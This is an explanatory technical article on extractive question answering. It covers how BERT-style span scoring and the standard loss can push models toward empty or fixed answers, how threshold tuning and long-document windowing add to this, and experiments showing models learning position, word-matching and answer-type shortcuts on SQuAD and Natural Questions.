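# Trivial answers in extractive question answering and how overall test scores hide them

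## Span extraction, its scores, and what counts as a trivial answer

In extractive question answering, a model answers a question by selecting a span, an unbroken run of words, from a given passage. Researchers use the task to test machine reading comprehension because a program can compare the selected span with one that a person marked. But a model can also get many answers right with rules that involve hardly any reading, and its average score over all questions can still look respectable.

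A short invented passage will do as an example:

> The lighthouse at Carrow Point opened in 1871. The engineer Ellen Marsh designed its tower. A storm destroyed the lamp room in 1903.

"Who designed the tower?" is answerable, and the right output is the span "Ellen Marsh". "Who rebuilt the lamp room?" is unanswerable because the passage mentions the lamp room and its destruction but not anyone rebuilding it. The right output is the empty answer, which means that the passage does not contain the answer. Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, call this kind of unanswerable question competitive because the passage contains something of the type the question asks for. Here that is a person, Ellen Marsh, whose name a system could wrongly return.

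Most question answering now uses language models that write their answers word by word, but span extraction is still used where the exact wording of a source matters, or as a small part of a larger program. In *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) built a tool that searches a library of computational linguistics papers and returns only verbatim text. Their extractor is an encoder, a model that computes a vector for each word of its input and generates no text. It labels every token as relevant or irrelevant, so it can return several spans or none. With 150 million parameters, it scored 53.6 out of 100 on word overlap, against 48.7 for the best language model they prompted, though the test had only 100 pairs of query and text, which members of the team annotated themselves. In *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text*, Kumar, Vidyaratne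 and colleagues (2026) use the older one-span design to locate two conflicting claims in a passage, asking the model one fixed question for each claim. Prompted language models can also extract spans, often about as well as fine-tuned encoders according to *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (2026), but they have no explicit mechanism for referring to parts of their input. A language model told to copy a span sometimes changes the wording, so *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) matches the output to the nearest text in the source.

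### How the model picks a span

The one-span design comes from *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), which introduced Google's encoder of that name. The model receives the question and the passage as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), with a special token, [CLS], at the front and a separator between the question and the passage. For each token $i$ it computes a vector $T_i$, which has 768 numbers in the smaller version of BERT. Every token's vector can draw on all the other tokens, so the vector for "Ellen" can differ between the question about the tower and the question about the lamp room. The architecture doesn't guarantee that this difference will be large or useful.

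Adapting BERT to the task adds only two new vectors, a start vector $S$ and an end vector $E$. The dot product $S \cdot T_i$ is the score of token $i$ as the start of the answer, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{S \cdot T_i}}{\sum_k e^{S \cdot T_k}}$$

The same formula with $E$ gives the probabilities for the end. Training raises the log-probabilities of the correct start and end. To produce an answer, the program adds the two scores for each candidate span,

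$$s_{i,j} = S \cdot T_i + E \cdot T_j, \qquad j \ge i,$$

and returns the span with the highest sum. The sum has no term for how well a start and an end fit together, so a strong start in one sentence can pair up with a strong end two sentences later. Practical systems limit the damage. Kumar and colleagues, for instance, consider only the 25 best starts and 25 best ends and allow no span longer than 80 tokens. They do this separately in each window, a window being one of the overlapping pieces into which a program cuts a long passage so that it fits the model's input.

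Devlin and colleagues treat the empty answer as a span that starts and ends at [CLS]. Its score is $s_{\text{null}} = S \cdot C + E \cdot C$, where $C$ is the vector of the [CLS] token. The model returns the best real span only if that span's score exceeds $s_{\text{null}} + \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold that the developers choose.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that for "Who designed the tower?" the token "Ellen" has a start score of 6.1 and "Marsh" an end score of 5.8. The span then scores 11.9 and [CLS] scores 2.7, so the output is "Ellen Marsh". For "Who rebuilt the lamp room?" the same span might score 5.6 and [CLS] 8.0. With $\tau = 0$ the output is empty, which is correct. With $\tau = -3$ the span only has to score above 5.0, so the model returns "Ellen Marsh" with the same weights. Devlin and colleagues set $\tau$ to the value that gives the highest F1 on the development set,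 the held-out questions that developers use for tuning. How often a model gives the empty answer therefore depends partly on this tuning, and so on how many unanswerable questions the development set contains.

### Exact match and F1

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), the paper behind the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, scored answers in two ways that are still standard. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer. F1 measures word overlap, so a partly correct span gets some credit. Before either comparison, the official scoring script for SQuAD 2.0 (Hugging Face keeps a copy) converts both answers to lower case and removes punctuation, extra spaces and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

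Suppose the reference is "Ellen Marsh" and the model returns "The engineer Ellen Marsh". After the clean-up the model's answer is "engineer ellen marsh", three words against two. The strings differ, so exact match is 0. Precision, the share of the model's words that also occur in the reference, is 2/3. Recall, the share of the reference's words that the model returned, is 2/2. F1 is their harmonic mean:

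$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} \cdot 1}{\tfrac{2}{3} + 1} = 0.8$$

If the model had copied the whole second sentence, precision would have fallen to 2/6 and F1 to 0.5. The answer would still get half the credit, even though the reader would have to find the name in it.

If a question has several reference answers, the script takes the best score among them, and the overall score is the average over all test questions. Partial credit is justified because people who understand a passage can still choose slightly different answers. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's answers against those of others, they got 77.0% exact match and 86.8% F1 on the test set. Most mismatches were minor differences, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough", which scores 0 on exact match and 0.67 on F1.

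The empty answer gets no partial credit. It scores 1 on both measures if the question is unanswerable and 0 if it is answerable. Any other answer to an unanswerable question scores 0, unless the script's clean-up reduces it to an empty string, as it does with the single word "the" or a lone full stop. A model that always returns such a token therefore gets full marks on every unanswerable question without ever pointing to [CLS].

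### SQuAD 1.1 and SQuAD 2.0

For the original dataset, Rajpurkar and colleagues had crowdworkers write up to five questions on each of some 23,000 Wikipedia paragraphs and highlight the answers in the text. The interface reminded workers to use their own words and disabled copying from the paragraph, which was meant to keep questions from simply repeating the sentence that answers them. In version 1.1 every question has an answer in its passage, at least by design. (On 2.6% of the development and test questions, at least one of the people who later supplied extra answers found none.)

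When an answer is guaranteed to exist, a model can pick the span that looks most related to the question without checking that the passage supports it. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018), in *Know What You Don't Know*, made this criticism of SQuAD 1.1 and built SQuAD 2.0 in response, adding 53,775 unanswerable questions about the same paragraphs. They asked crowdworkers to refer to things the paragraph mentions, so that a count of shared words could not separate the unanswerable questions from the rest. They also asked them to make sure that the paragraph contains a plausible wrong answer, so that a check for something of the right type could not do so either. About half of all wrong answers that the tested systems gave to unanswerable questions exactly matched these plausible answers.

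The three authors also checked 100 of the unanswerable development questions by hand. In 21 of them the writer had swapped a name, number or date, and in 20 the writer had used an antonym. Another 24 asked for something the paragraph does not imply, as "Who rebuilt the lamp room?" does. Seven were actually answerable, so even a perfect reader would lose a few points on this part of the data.

| Part | SQuAD 1.1, all questions | SQuAD 2.0, all questions | SQuAD 2.0, unanswerable | Share unanswerable |
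|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 87,599 | 130,319 | 43,498 | 33% |
| Development | 10,570 | 11,873 | 5,945 | 50% |
| Test | 9,533 | 8,862 | 4,332 | 49% |

Unanswerable questions make up 33% of the training data but 50% of the development and test data. The shares differ because the development and test sets exclude every article that has no unanswerable questions, while the training set keeps 157 such articles. As a result, the empty answer is correct for half of the development questions.

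### Shortcuts and degenerate solutions

The general notion of a shortcut comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines it as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. Such a rule fits both the training data and test data from the same source, so ordinary testing does not catch it, but it fails on data that differ systematically. In the paper's toy example, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing once the positions changed, because it had learned to use location where a person would have used shape.

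In extractive question answering, the intended solution is to find the part of the passage that states the answer and to return nothing when no part does. A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on much of a dataset without reading the passage for the answer. A degenerate solution is an extreme shortcut whose output hardly depends on the question or the passage. Whether a rule counts as either depends on the dataset. Always giving the empty answer is right on a third of the training questions in SQuAD 2.0, but it is wrong on every question in SQuAD 1.1, so it is not a solution of any kind there.

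The table applies each of the most important rules to the lighthouse passage, ordered from the rule that uses the least of the input to the one that uses the most.

| Rule | What it uses | "Who designed the tower?" | "Who rebuilt the lamp room?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the empty answer | Nothing | Empty: wrong | Empty: right |
| One fixed token, here the first of the passage | One position | "The": wrong | "The": counted as empty, so right |
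| First name in the first sentence | The opening of the passage | "Carrow Point": wrong | "Carrow Point": wrong |
| Name or date nearest to the question's words | Words that question and passage share | "Ellen Marsh": right | "1903": wrong |
| Only entity of the right type | The question word, and the kinds of things the passage names | "Ellen Marsh": right | "Ellen Marsh": wrong |

The empty answer and the fixed token are degenerate solutions. The first-sentence rule ignores the question, but it counts as an ordinary shortcut because its output changes with the passage and it would be right on "Where is the lighthouse?" The nearest-words rule has long been used as a baseline. In 2016, Rajpurkar and colleagues ran a related method that keeps the candidates whose sentence shares the most words and word pairs with the question, then chooses among them. The type rule can abstain correctly. If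 the question is how much the tower cost, the rule returns nothing because the passage contains no sum of money.

A model can get both lighthouse questions right without understanding the passage, even though none of the five rules does. Combining the type rule with a crude check for shared words is enough. The combined rule returns the only person in the passage if the question's verb occurs there, and otherwise returns nothing. It correctly returns "Ellen Marsh" for the question with "designed", which occurs in the passage, and nothing for the one with "rebuilt", which does not. A question like "Who destroyed the tower?" exposes the rule. The storm destroyed only the lamp room, but the rule names Ellen Marsh because "destroyed" is in the passage.

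## How training arrives at an empty or fixed answer

Ordinary training can lead a model to return an empty answer to every question, because the standard loss function gives every unanswerable question the same label, while the labels of answerable questions are scattered across the passage.

### The loss and its best constant prediction

Number the tokens of an input $x$, which holds the question and the passage, from 0 upwards, so that [CLS] is token 0. If the marked answer starts at token $s$ and ends at token $e$, the loss on that input is

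$$L = -\log p_{\text{start}}(s \mid x) - \log p_{\text{end}}(e \mid x),$$

where the two probabilities come from the softmax formulas for the start and the end. The loss is 0 if the model puts all its probability on the correct two tokens, and it grows as the probability there shrinks. For an unanswerable question, Devlin and colleagues set $s = e = 0$, so the loss becomes

$$L = -\log p_{\text{start}}(0 \mid x) - \log p_{\text{end}}(0 \mid x).$$

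Tran and Kretchmar (2024) write in *Towards Robust Extractive Question Answering Models* that most extractive models still used this loss six years later, and they propose a different loss.

Now suppose that a model ignores $x$ and gives the same start probabilities $q_0, q_1, q_2, \dots$ to every input. Let $f_k$ be the share of training labels whose start is token $k$. The model's average loss for the start is then

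$$-\sum_k f_k \log q_k \;=\; -\sum_k f_k \log f_k \;+\; \sum_k f_k \log \frac{f_k}{q_k}.$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the labels, $H(f)$, which does not depend on the model. The second term is never negative and is 0 only if $q_k = f_k$ for every $k$. So the best prediction that ignores the input assigns each position a probability equal to its frequency among the labels, and its loss is $H(f)$. The same holds for the end position.

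In the SQuAD 2.0 training data, 33% of the labels are at [CLS], which stands for the empty answer. Suppose the other 67% are spread evenly over 300 passage positions, or 0.22% each. A model that predicts only these frequencies gives [CLS] about 150 times the probability of any other position, both as the start and as the end of the answer. Its highest-scoring answer is therefore empty for every question, although two thirds of the training questions are answerable. The empty answer leads by $2 \ln 150$, or about 10 points, in the scores that go into the softmax.

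The model settles on the empty answer even though most questions are answerable, because the labels for answerable questions are split among hundreds of positions while the empty labels all fall on [CLS]. A classifier that only had to choose between "answerable" and "unanswerable" would settle on "answerable", the majority class. Real answers don't spread evenly, but [CLS] only needs more labels than any other single position. With an even spread over 300 positions, it would have the most even if only 1% of the labels were empty.

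If no label is at [CLS], the best constant prediction favours the most common start position and the most common end position, and the model returns whatever tokens are at those positions. In either case, the derivation identifies the best constant prediction but doesn't show that training stops there.

### Long documents give mostly empty labels

Splitting a long passage into windows also produces empty labels, even when the question is answerable. Each window becomes a separate training input. Hugging Face's *Question answering*, a chapter of an online course, describes the usual method, in which a window that doesn't contain the whole answer gets the label (0, 0), the same label as an unanswerable question. In the chapter's demonstration, four answerable SQuAD questions become 19 windows of 100 tokens, and 11 of the 19 get the empty label. One of the answers, "the Main Building", starts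 at token 83 in the first window, token 51 in the second and token 19 in the third. The same answer can therefore have several start positions, while the empty label is always at 0.

Empty labels hardly matter in normal use with SQuAD because its passages are short. At the course's setting of 384 tokens per input, the 87,599 training questions of SQuAD 1.1 give 88,729 windows. Neighbouring windows overlap by 128 tokens, so at least one window per question holds the whole answer unless the answer is extraordinarily long. At most the 1,130 extra windows, or 1.3% of the total, can therefore have the empty label.

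Long documents are another matter. Take one of 3,000 tokens. An input of 384 tokens has room for 366 passage tokens once a 15-token question and three special tokens are in place. If each window starts 128 tokens after the one before, the number of windows is

$$\left\lceil \frac{3000 - 366}{128} \right\rceil + 1 = 22.$$

A four-token answer fits inside a 366-token window at 363 positions. Windows start 128 tokens apart, so two or three contain the answer ($363/128 \approx 2.8$), or only one if the answer is near the beginning or end of the document. The other 19 or 20 of the document's 22 windows usually get the empty label, so about 90% of the labels are empty even though the question has an answer.

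A different step changes this share very little. The share of windows with the answer is roughly the length of a window divided by the length of the document, here 366/3,000 or 12%, because a longer step reduces both the windows that contain the answer and the windows that don't. (There is a trap in the terminology. "Stride" means the step in the BERT papers, but in Hugging Face's library it means the overlap. Setting it to 128 there gives a step of 238 tokens and 13 windows, of which one or two contain the answer.)

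Natural Questions has this problem on a large scale. The dataset pairs real Google queries with Wikipedia pages on which annotators marked the answer, if they found one. In *A BERT Baseline for the Natural Questions*, Alberti, Lee and Collins (2019) used inputs of 512 tokens and a step of 128, which gave about 30 windows per question. With that many windows per page, and no marked answer on 51% of the pages, about 98% of the windows were empty, meaning they contained no marked answer. For training, they kept only one in fifty of the empty windows, which left some 500,000 windows in total, roughly half of them empty.

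Thinning out the windows doesn't change the best constant answer. With half the labels at [CLS] and the other half spread over hundreds of positions, it is still empty. What changes is how much a model can gain by using its input. If 98% of the labels are empty and the rest spread evenly over 500 positions, the constant prediction already has a loss of about 0.22 for the start, so even perfect reading could lower the average loss by only 0.22. With half the labels empty, the constant prediction has a loss of about 3.8. (An uneven spread would make both figures smaller.)

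The resulting model reached a short-answer F1 of 52.7 on the development set, compared with 35.7 for the better of two earlier systems. Alberti and colleagues report no run without the thinning, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from it. They also started from a BERT model already trained on SQuAD 1.1, so their model could pick out spans before it was trained on any empty labels.

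In *Frustratingly Easy Natural Question Answering*, Pan, Chakravarti and colleagues at IBM (2019) compared different rates of keeping empty windows. A preliminary model scored 45.2, 46.2, 46.5 and 45.9 F1 on short answers when they kept 1%, 2%, 4% and 5% of the windows, respectively. The best result, 47.0, came from keeping 1% of the empty windows from answerable questions and 4% of those from unanswerable ones, a split the team tried after noticing that early models were overconfident on unanswerable questions. These differences are small, and the team mentions that slight changes in the learning rate could shift the final F1 by a couple of points, so the ranking of the rates may not hold up. The figures do suggest that the exact rate matters little within this range.

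### Where the threshold ends up

Thinning creates a mismatch. During training, half of the windows Alberti and colleagues used were empty, but in use the model has to go through all the windows of a page, nearly all of them empty, and each gives it another chance to return a wrong span. To compare spans from different windows, they take the score of the span and subtract the score of [CLS] in the same window:

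$$g = (\text{start score} + \text{end score of the span}) - (\text{start score} + \text{end score of [CLS]}).$$

This is the log odds of the span against the empty answer. The program returns the span with the highest $g$ on the whole page, and a threshold on $g$ then determines whether it counts as an answer. For a single passage, this is the same rule that Devlin and colleagues use with threshold $\tau$, because a span's score exceeds $s_{\text{null}} + \tau$ exactly when $g > \tau$.

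A threshold can correct for a mismatch between training and use. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that on SQuAD 2.0, a threshold tuned for F1 did slightly better than taking the model's most probable output. They suggested that this may be because the share of unanswerable questions differs between training and testing.

But tuning for the overall score also favours the empty answer whenever the model is poor at finding spans. Let $p$ be the probability that a question is unanswerable, and let $r$ be the F1 that the model's best span can be expected to get if the question is answerable. The empty answer then scores $p$ on average and the span scores $(1-p)\,r$, so the empty answer is the better bet when

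$$p > \frac{r}{1+r}.$$

For a model whose spans are always right, $r = 1$ and the empty answer has the higher expected score only if the question is more likely unanswerable than not. For a model whose spans get half credit, the empty answer has the higher expected score once the probability that the question is unanswerable exceeds one third. Such a model scores better on average by returning the empty answer to a question that has a 60% chance of being answerable.

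An invented development set shows how this affects a tuned threshold. It has 50 answerable and 50 unanswerable questions, and when the model gives a span for an answerable question, the span's F1 averages 0.6. At some threshold the model gives the empty answer to 40 of the unanswerable questions and 15 of the answerable ones, so it scores $40 + 35 \times 0.6 = 61$ points out of 100. At a slightly higher threshold it gives the empty answer to five more unanswerable questions and eight more answerable ones, and scores $45 + 27 \times 0.6 = 61.2$. A tuning program picks the higher threshold for a gain of 0.2 points, although the average F1 across all the answerable questions drops from 0.42 to 0.324.

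If the model's scores carried no information about which questions are answerable, the tuning program would set $\tau$ so high that the output is always empty. This model would score 30 points by always returning a span and 50 by never returning one, and any threshold in between would give a score between those two.

These outcomes depend on the score that developers tune for. In Natural Questions, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall over the whole set. A system that never answers has a recall of 0 and therefore an F1 of 0, so tuning for F1 doesn't reward leaving every question unanswered. However, the official Natural Questions scoring script searches for the best threshold itself, as Pan and colleagues describe, so it gives a development score at the threshold that works best on those same questions.

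### Spans that join two answers

Because the model scores an answer's start and end independently, it can join the start of one candidate to the end of another. *Rethinking the Objectives of Extractive Question Answering* (Fajcik, Jon and Smrz, 2020) gives an example. The question asks for the name of the atom bomb dropped on Hiroshima, and the passage mentions the "little boy" bomb and then, a sentence later, the "fat man" bomb dropped on Nagasaki. BERT gave the highest probability, 33.3%, to a span that started at "little boy" and ended at "fat man". It gave 32.2% to the correct answer, "little boy", and 23.5% to "fat man".

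Let the start probabilities of the earlier and the later candidate be $a_1$ and $a_2$, and their end probabilities $b_1$ and $b_2$. The correct pairs have the products $a_1 b_1$ and $a_2 b_2$, and the joined span has $a_1 b_2$. The joined span beats both whenever the earlier candidate has the higher start probability ($a_1 > a_2$) and the later one has the higher end probability ($b_2 > b_1$). If the model gives the two candidates nearly equal probabilities, tiny differences in these directions are enough for the joined span to win.

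F1 understates the error. After the scoring script's clean-up, the joined answer has 15 words, two of which match the reference, so its F1 is 0.24. Answering only "fat man" would score 0.

A joint objective removes the assumption that the start and end of the answer are independent. Fajcik and colleagues compute a score for every pair of start and end tokens from the two tokens' vectors and apply one softmax to all the pairs, so the loss is $-\log p(s, e \mid x)$. Their preferred version, the compound objective, also includes the old start and end losses during training, but uses only the joint probability to choose the answer. The table gives BERT's exact match / F1 scores, averaged over ten training runs.

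| Objective | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 81.31 / 88.65 | 73.89 / 76.74 | 65.66 / 78.20 |
| Joint | 81.33 / 88.13 | 72.66 / 75.04 | 67.75 / 78.70 |
| Compound | 81.83 / 88.52 | 73.53 / 76.14 | 67.75 / 78.81 |

With the compound objective, exact match rises on SQuAD 1.1 while F1 falls slightly, which is consistent with losing the partial credit that joined spans earn. Fajcik and colleagues examined 200 SQuAD 1.1 questions on which the independent and compound models disagreed. The independent model had joined several candidates in ten of them, and the compound model in none. ALBERT, a stronger encoder, made almost no such errors on that dataset with either objective. The gain is larger on Natural Questions, but the researchers warn that it may be exaggerated. Some of those questions have several marked answers, and the version of the data they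 used accepts any one of them but penalises a model that covers them all.

They also tried a third design, in which the model first predicts a start and then an end that depends on it. This mostly did no better than the independent objective. The model gave too much probability to one start, and its second to fifth most probable answers had the same start as the first 90% of the time.

Training with any of these objectives can still lead a model to favour the empty answer. The derivation for the constant prediction also applies to pairs, so the best joint prediction that ignores the input gives each pair a probability equal to its frequency. In SQuAD 2.0, the pair ([CLS], [CLS]) still gets 33%, while the other 67% is spread over thousands of possible spans, so the empty answer leads by at least as much as before. Nobody seems to have measured whether this makes collapse more common. Fajcik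 and colleagues found that BERT recognised unanswerable questions slightly less accurately with the new objectives, at 78.1% for the joint objective and 79.3% for the compound one, against 79.9% for the independent one. When they disabled the empty answer and tested only answerable questions, the compound model again had the better exact match, 81.5 against 80.7. They suspect that choosing among so many pairs takes up capacity the model could otherwise use to detect missing answers, but they did not test this.

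### A passing phase or the final result

The gradient of the start loss gives good reason to expect a model to move towards the constant prediction first. The derivative of this loss with respect to the score of token $k$ is $p_k - y_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled token and 0 for all others. At the beginning of fine-tuning the start and end vectors are random, so the probabilities are roughly even, about 0.3% each for 301 positions. Averaged over many questions from SQuAD 2.0, the derivative for [CLS] is then about $0.003 - 0.33$, which strongly raises the score of [CLS] whatever the question. For any other position the average is only about 0.001, which has little effect on the score. The average derivative for [CLS] reaches zero once the average probability of [CLS] is 33%. After that, the model can lower its loss only by treating different inputs differently.

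Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024) studied this sequence in other kinds of networks in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*. They proved that deep linear networks with bias terms (constants added regardless of the input) first learn the average of the labels when trained to reduce squared error. Such networks learn stronger patterns in the data faster, and a bias term strengthens the one pattern that all examples share. They also measured this phase in convolutional networks trained to classify images. Early in training, these networks gave nearly the same output for every image, and the distance between their average output and the best constant output fell almost to zero. Later, the outputs for different images separated and the networks learned the task.

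The proof does not cover BERT, which is not linear and which developers fine-tune with a different loss, and Rubruck and colleagues did not measure question answering models. However, they also found that the early phase can appear without bias terms if the inputs have enough in common. This makes the idea more plausible for span extraction, where the design of Devlin and colleagues adds only two vectors and no bias terms. There is good reason to expect the early collapse in a question answering model, and the training logs can be used to determine how long it lasts.

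Developers can first check the training loss against their own labels. They count the start and end positions, compute the two entropies, and compare the sum with the loss. In the simplified SQuAD 2.0 example, the start loss begins near $\ln 301 = 5.7$ and the constant prediction brings it down to 4.4. If the loss falls by that much and then levels off, label counts alone can account for the drop. The comparison needs the same scale on both sides, since some programs add the terms of the loss and others, like that of Pan and colleagues, average them. The counts also have to come from the labels that remain after any thinning. When 98% of the windows are labeled empty, a start loss of 0.22 looks excellent but may mean that the model ignores its input completely.

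A second check is to run the model on a few hundred varied questions at each saved checkpoint and compare the outputs. If nearly all are empty, or nearly all are the same token, the model may have collapsed. The probabilities behind the outputs are a clearer sign. If the model is making the constant prediction, the probability of [CLS] is close to 33% on every question, answerable or not. If it is 25% on most answerable questions and 60% on most unanswerable ones, the model has begun to use its input, even if every output is still empty because no single span is more probable than [CLS].

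A collapse to a constant answer that appears in one early check and is gone by the next was temporary. If it lasts until the end of training, the cause may be in the data. When the labels have no usable relation to the inputs, a constant prediction is the best one available, and more training won't help. A mistake in aligning answers with tokens can have this effect. Hugging Face's code assigns the label (0, 0) to an answer that falls outside a window and shows no error message, so wrong character positions can turn answerable questions into empty labels.

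An unlucky run can also be the cause. Devlin and colleagues found that fine-tuning the larger BERT was sometimes unstable on small datasets, so they restarted it several times with different data orders and initial weights for the new layer, and kept the model that did best on the development set. They were working on sentence classification tasks and did not describe the outputs of the failed runs, so it is unclear whether those runs had collapsed to a constant. Restarts can partly distinguish bad luck from faulty labels, because an unlucky run should recover with another seed, while faulty labels will produce the same plateau every time.

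## Which cues a model learns when several would do

A constant answer is the best a model can do only if nothing in the input helps predict the labels, and in real datasets many things do. The answer to a SQuAD question may be the only date in the passage and appear in a first sentence that also shares the most words with the question. A model could answer correctly using any of these cues or by reading the passage, and its score would be the same.

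Researchers use a biased-training experiment to test which cue a model learns. They write a rule for whether a particular shortcut solves a question, and use it to split the data into shortcut and anti-shortcut examples. Then they train a model on the shortcut examples alone and test it on both kinds. All the training labels are correct, so a model that learned to read would do well on both, while one that learned the shortcut would score much lower on the anti-shortcut examples. Because the biased training set is smaller than the original, they also train a control model on the same number of examples drawn at random.

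### Answers only in the first sentence

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) ran this experiment on SQuAD 1.1 in *Look at the First Sentence*. They trained models on only the 28,263 training questions whose answer is in the first sentence of the passage, then tested them on the ordinary development set, in which 3,637 of the 10,570 questions have a first-sentence answer. Besides BERT, they used BiDAF, an older and much smaller network, and XLNet, a pretrained encoder that represents positions relative to one another. The table gives F1 scores.

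| Training data | BiDAF | BERT | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 87,599 questions | 76.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| 28,263 questions drawn at random | 70.5 | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| 28,263 questions answered in the first sentence | 27.9 | 37.5 | 45.3 |

Removing two thirds of the training data lowered BERT's score by 3.6 points, and the training set's bias toward answers in the first sentence lowered it by another 47.6. BERT's average was 37.5, but it scored 85.8 on questions with the answer in the first sentence and 12.1 on all the others. If the development set had had the same bias as the training set, the developers would have seen a score of 85.8, which would not have revealed the problem.

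The biased model learned to ignore everything after the first sentence, but it still used the question. A first sentence contains many possible spans, and a model could hardly reach 85.8 there without using the question to choose among them.

Two changes to the training passages removed most of the damage. Ko and colleagues raised BERT's F1 to 81.9 by shuffling the sentences of each passage, which spreads the answers over many positions. Cutting off everything after the first sentence raised it to 81.2, probably because training then had no later words whose scores it could lower. Neither change is a good fix for practical use, since a model can't learn to combine sentences from scrambled or one-sentence passages.

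The correction that Ko and colleagues recommend leaves the passages alone and changes the loss. During training, the program adds a bonus to the log-probability of every token in the first sentence:

$$\hat{p}_i = \text{softmax}\big(\log p_i + g(x)\, b_i\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the model's own probability for token $i$, and $b_i$ is 1 inside the first sentence and 0 outside it. The network computes the positive factor $g(x)$ from the input. The loss uses $\hat{p}$, but at test time the program drops the bonus and uses $p$ alone. Since the bonus already favours the first sentence, the model needs to learn less of that preference itself.

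The size of the bonus matters a lot. With $g$ fixed at 1, a token in the first sentence is favored by a factor of $e$, or about 2.7, and BERT's F1 rose only from 37.5 to 42.2. When the network learned $g$, the value averaged 7.42, which is a factor of about 1,700. F1 then reached 81.6, with 85.2 on answers in the first sentence and 79.8 elsewhere. The overall F1 was 3.4 points below the control, even though every training answer was in the first sentence. The method requires developers to know the bias beforehand, and this version corrects for a sentence's place in the passage but not for an answer's position relative to the question's words.

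Models can also learn a bias toward later positions. BERT scored 43.1 on the full development set when trained only on answers in the second sentence, and 66.7 when trained only on answers in the fifth sentence or later. Ko and colleagues attribute the milder effect with later answers to blurred boundaries, since the fifth sentence starts at a different token in each passage.

A recent experiment on search models also suggests that training data affects which cues a model learns. In *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, Yu, Han and Park (2026) fine-tuned eight pretrained models as dense retrievers, which turn queries and documents into vectors and rank documents by similarity. They trained each model four separate times on about 41,000 queries, with the relevant text at the beginning, in the middle, at the end, or spread evenly over all three. All eight models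 became best at finding text in the position their training data emphasised, although the encoders had started with a mild bias towards beginnings and the decoders towards endings. BERT scored 53% lower at its worst position than at its best when trained on endings, and 14% lower when trained on the even spread.

### Position, shared words and answer type in competition

Ko and colleagues show that a model can learn a position shortcut, but they don't show whether it would learn position over another cue that works equally well. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, test three cues directly against each other, using a separate rule for each cue to split the data.

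Under the position rule, a question is a shortcut example if its answer is in the first sentence of the passage. Under the word-matching rule, the answer must be in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question. The type rule requires the answer to be a named entity, such as a person, place or date, and the passage to contain no other entity of that type. A program can apply all three rules and will get the same split every time.

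Four questions about the lighthouse passage show how the rules divide the data. The passage has three sentences, which cover the lighthouse's opening at Carrow Point in 1871, Ellen Marsh's design of the tower, and the storm that destroyed the lamp room in 1903.

| Question | Answer | Position | Word matching | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the lighthouse? | Carrow Point | works | works | works |
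| When did the building with the lamp room open? | 1871 | works | fails | fails |
| When did a storm destroy the lamp room? | 1903 | fails | works | fails |
| Who designed the tower below the lamp room? | Ellen Marsh | fails | fails | works |

In the question about the building, the longest run of words it shares with the passage is "the lamp room", which leads to the last sentence instead of the answer. The type rule also fails on this question because the passage contains two dates.

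Shinoda and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa (which has the same architecture but different pretraining) only on questions that all three shortcuts solve, like the one about the lighthouse's location. Then they tested the models on questions that only one of the shortcuts solves. On both SQuAD 1.1 and Natural Questions, both models scored highest throughout training on the questions that only the position shortcut solves. Scores on those questions rose steeply within the first several hundred steps.

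The models also learned cues other than position. They did better on questions that can be solved by word matching alone, or by answer type alone, than on questions that none of the shortcuts solves. Shinoda and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned a mixture of cues. This is expected, because the position rule only narrows the search to a sentence, and the model needs another cue to pick the answer within it. RoBERTa did better than BERT on questions where no shortcut worked, so what a model learned in pretraining also affects how much it depends on these cues.

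Each test group contains different questions, which weakens the comparison. If the questions that can be solved only by position are easier in other ways, the ranking would partly reflect that.

### Measuring how easy a cue is to learn

Shinoda and colleagues also measured how easy each cue is to learn, using description length. Suppose that a sender and a receiver both have the passages and questions, but only the sender has the answers and wants to transmit them in as few bits as possible. If both use the same model to predict the answers, an answer with predicted probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits. An answer with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1,000 takes about ten.

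The model has to learn during the transmission. It starts with uniform guesses for the first 0.1% of the answers. The researchers then train it on that portion, use it to encode the answers up to 0.2%, train a fresh model on everything sent so far, and so on, roughly doubling the data each time. The description length is the total number of bits:

$$L = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \; \sum_{(x,\,a) \in B_k} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_{k-1}(a \mid x)}$$

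Here $B_k$ is the $k$-th of $K$ portions, $x$ is a passage with its question, and $a$ is the answer. The probability $p_{k-1}$ comes from the model trained on all the portions before $B_k$, and $p_0$ is the uniform guess. The total is small if a few dozen examples are enough to learn a cue, because nearly all the later answers then add little to it, and large if the model needs thousands.

For each shortcut, the researchers built a training set of questions that only that shortcut solves. Each set had 1,400 questions for SQuAD 1.1 and 4,000 for Natural Questions, so the figures, given in thousands of bits (kbits), are comparable only within a dataset.

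| Only working shortcut | SQuAD 1.1, BERT | SQuAD 1.1, RoBERTa | Natural Questions, BERT | Natural Questions, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 4.65 | 4.22 | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| Type | 5.75 | 4.52 | 11.76 | 8.83 |

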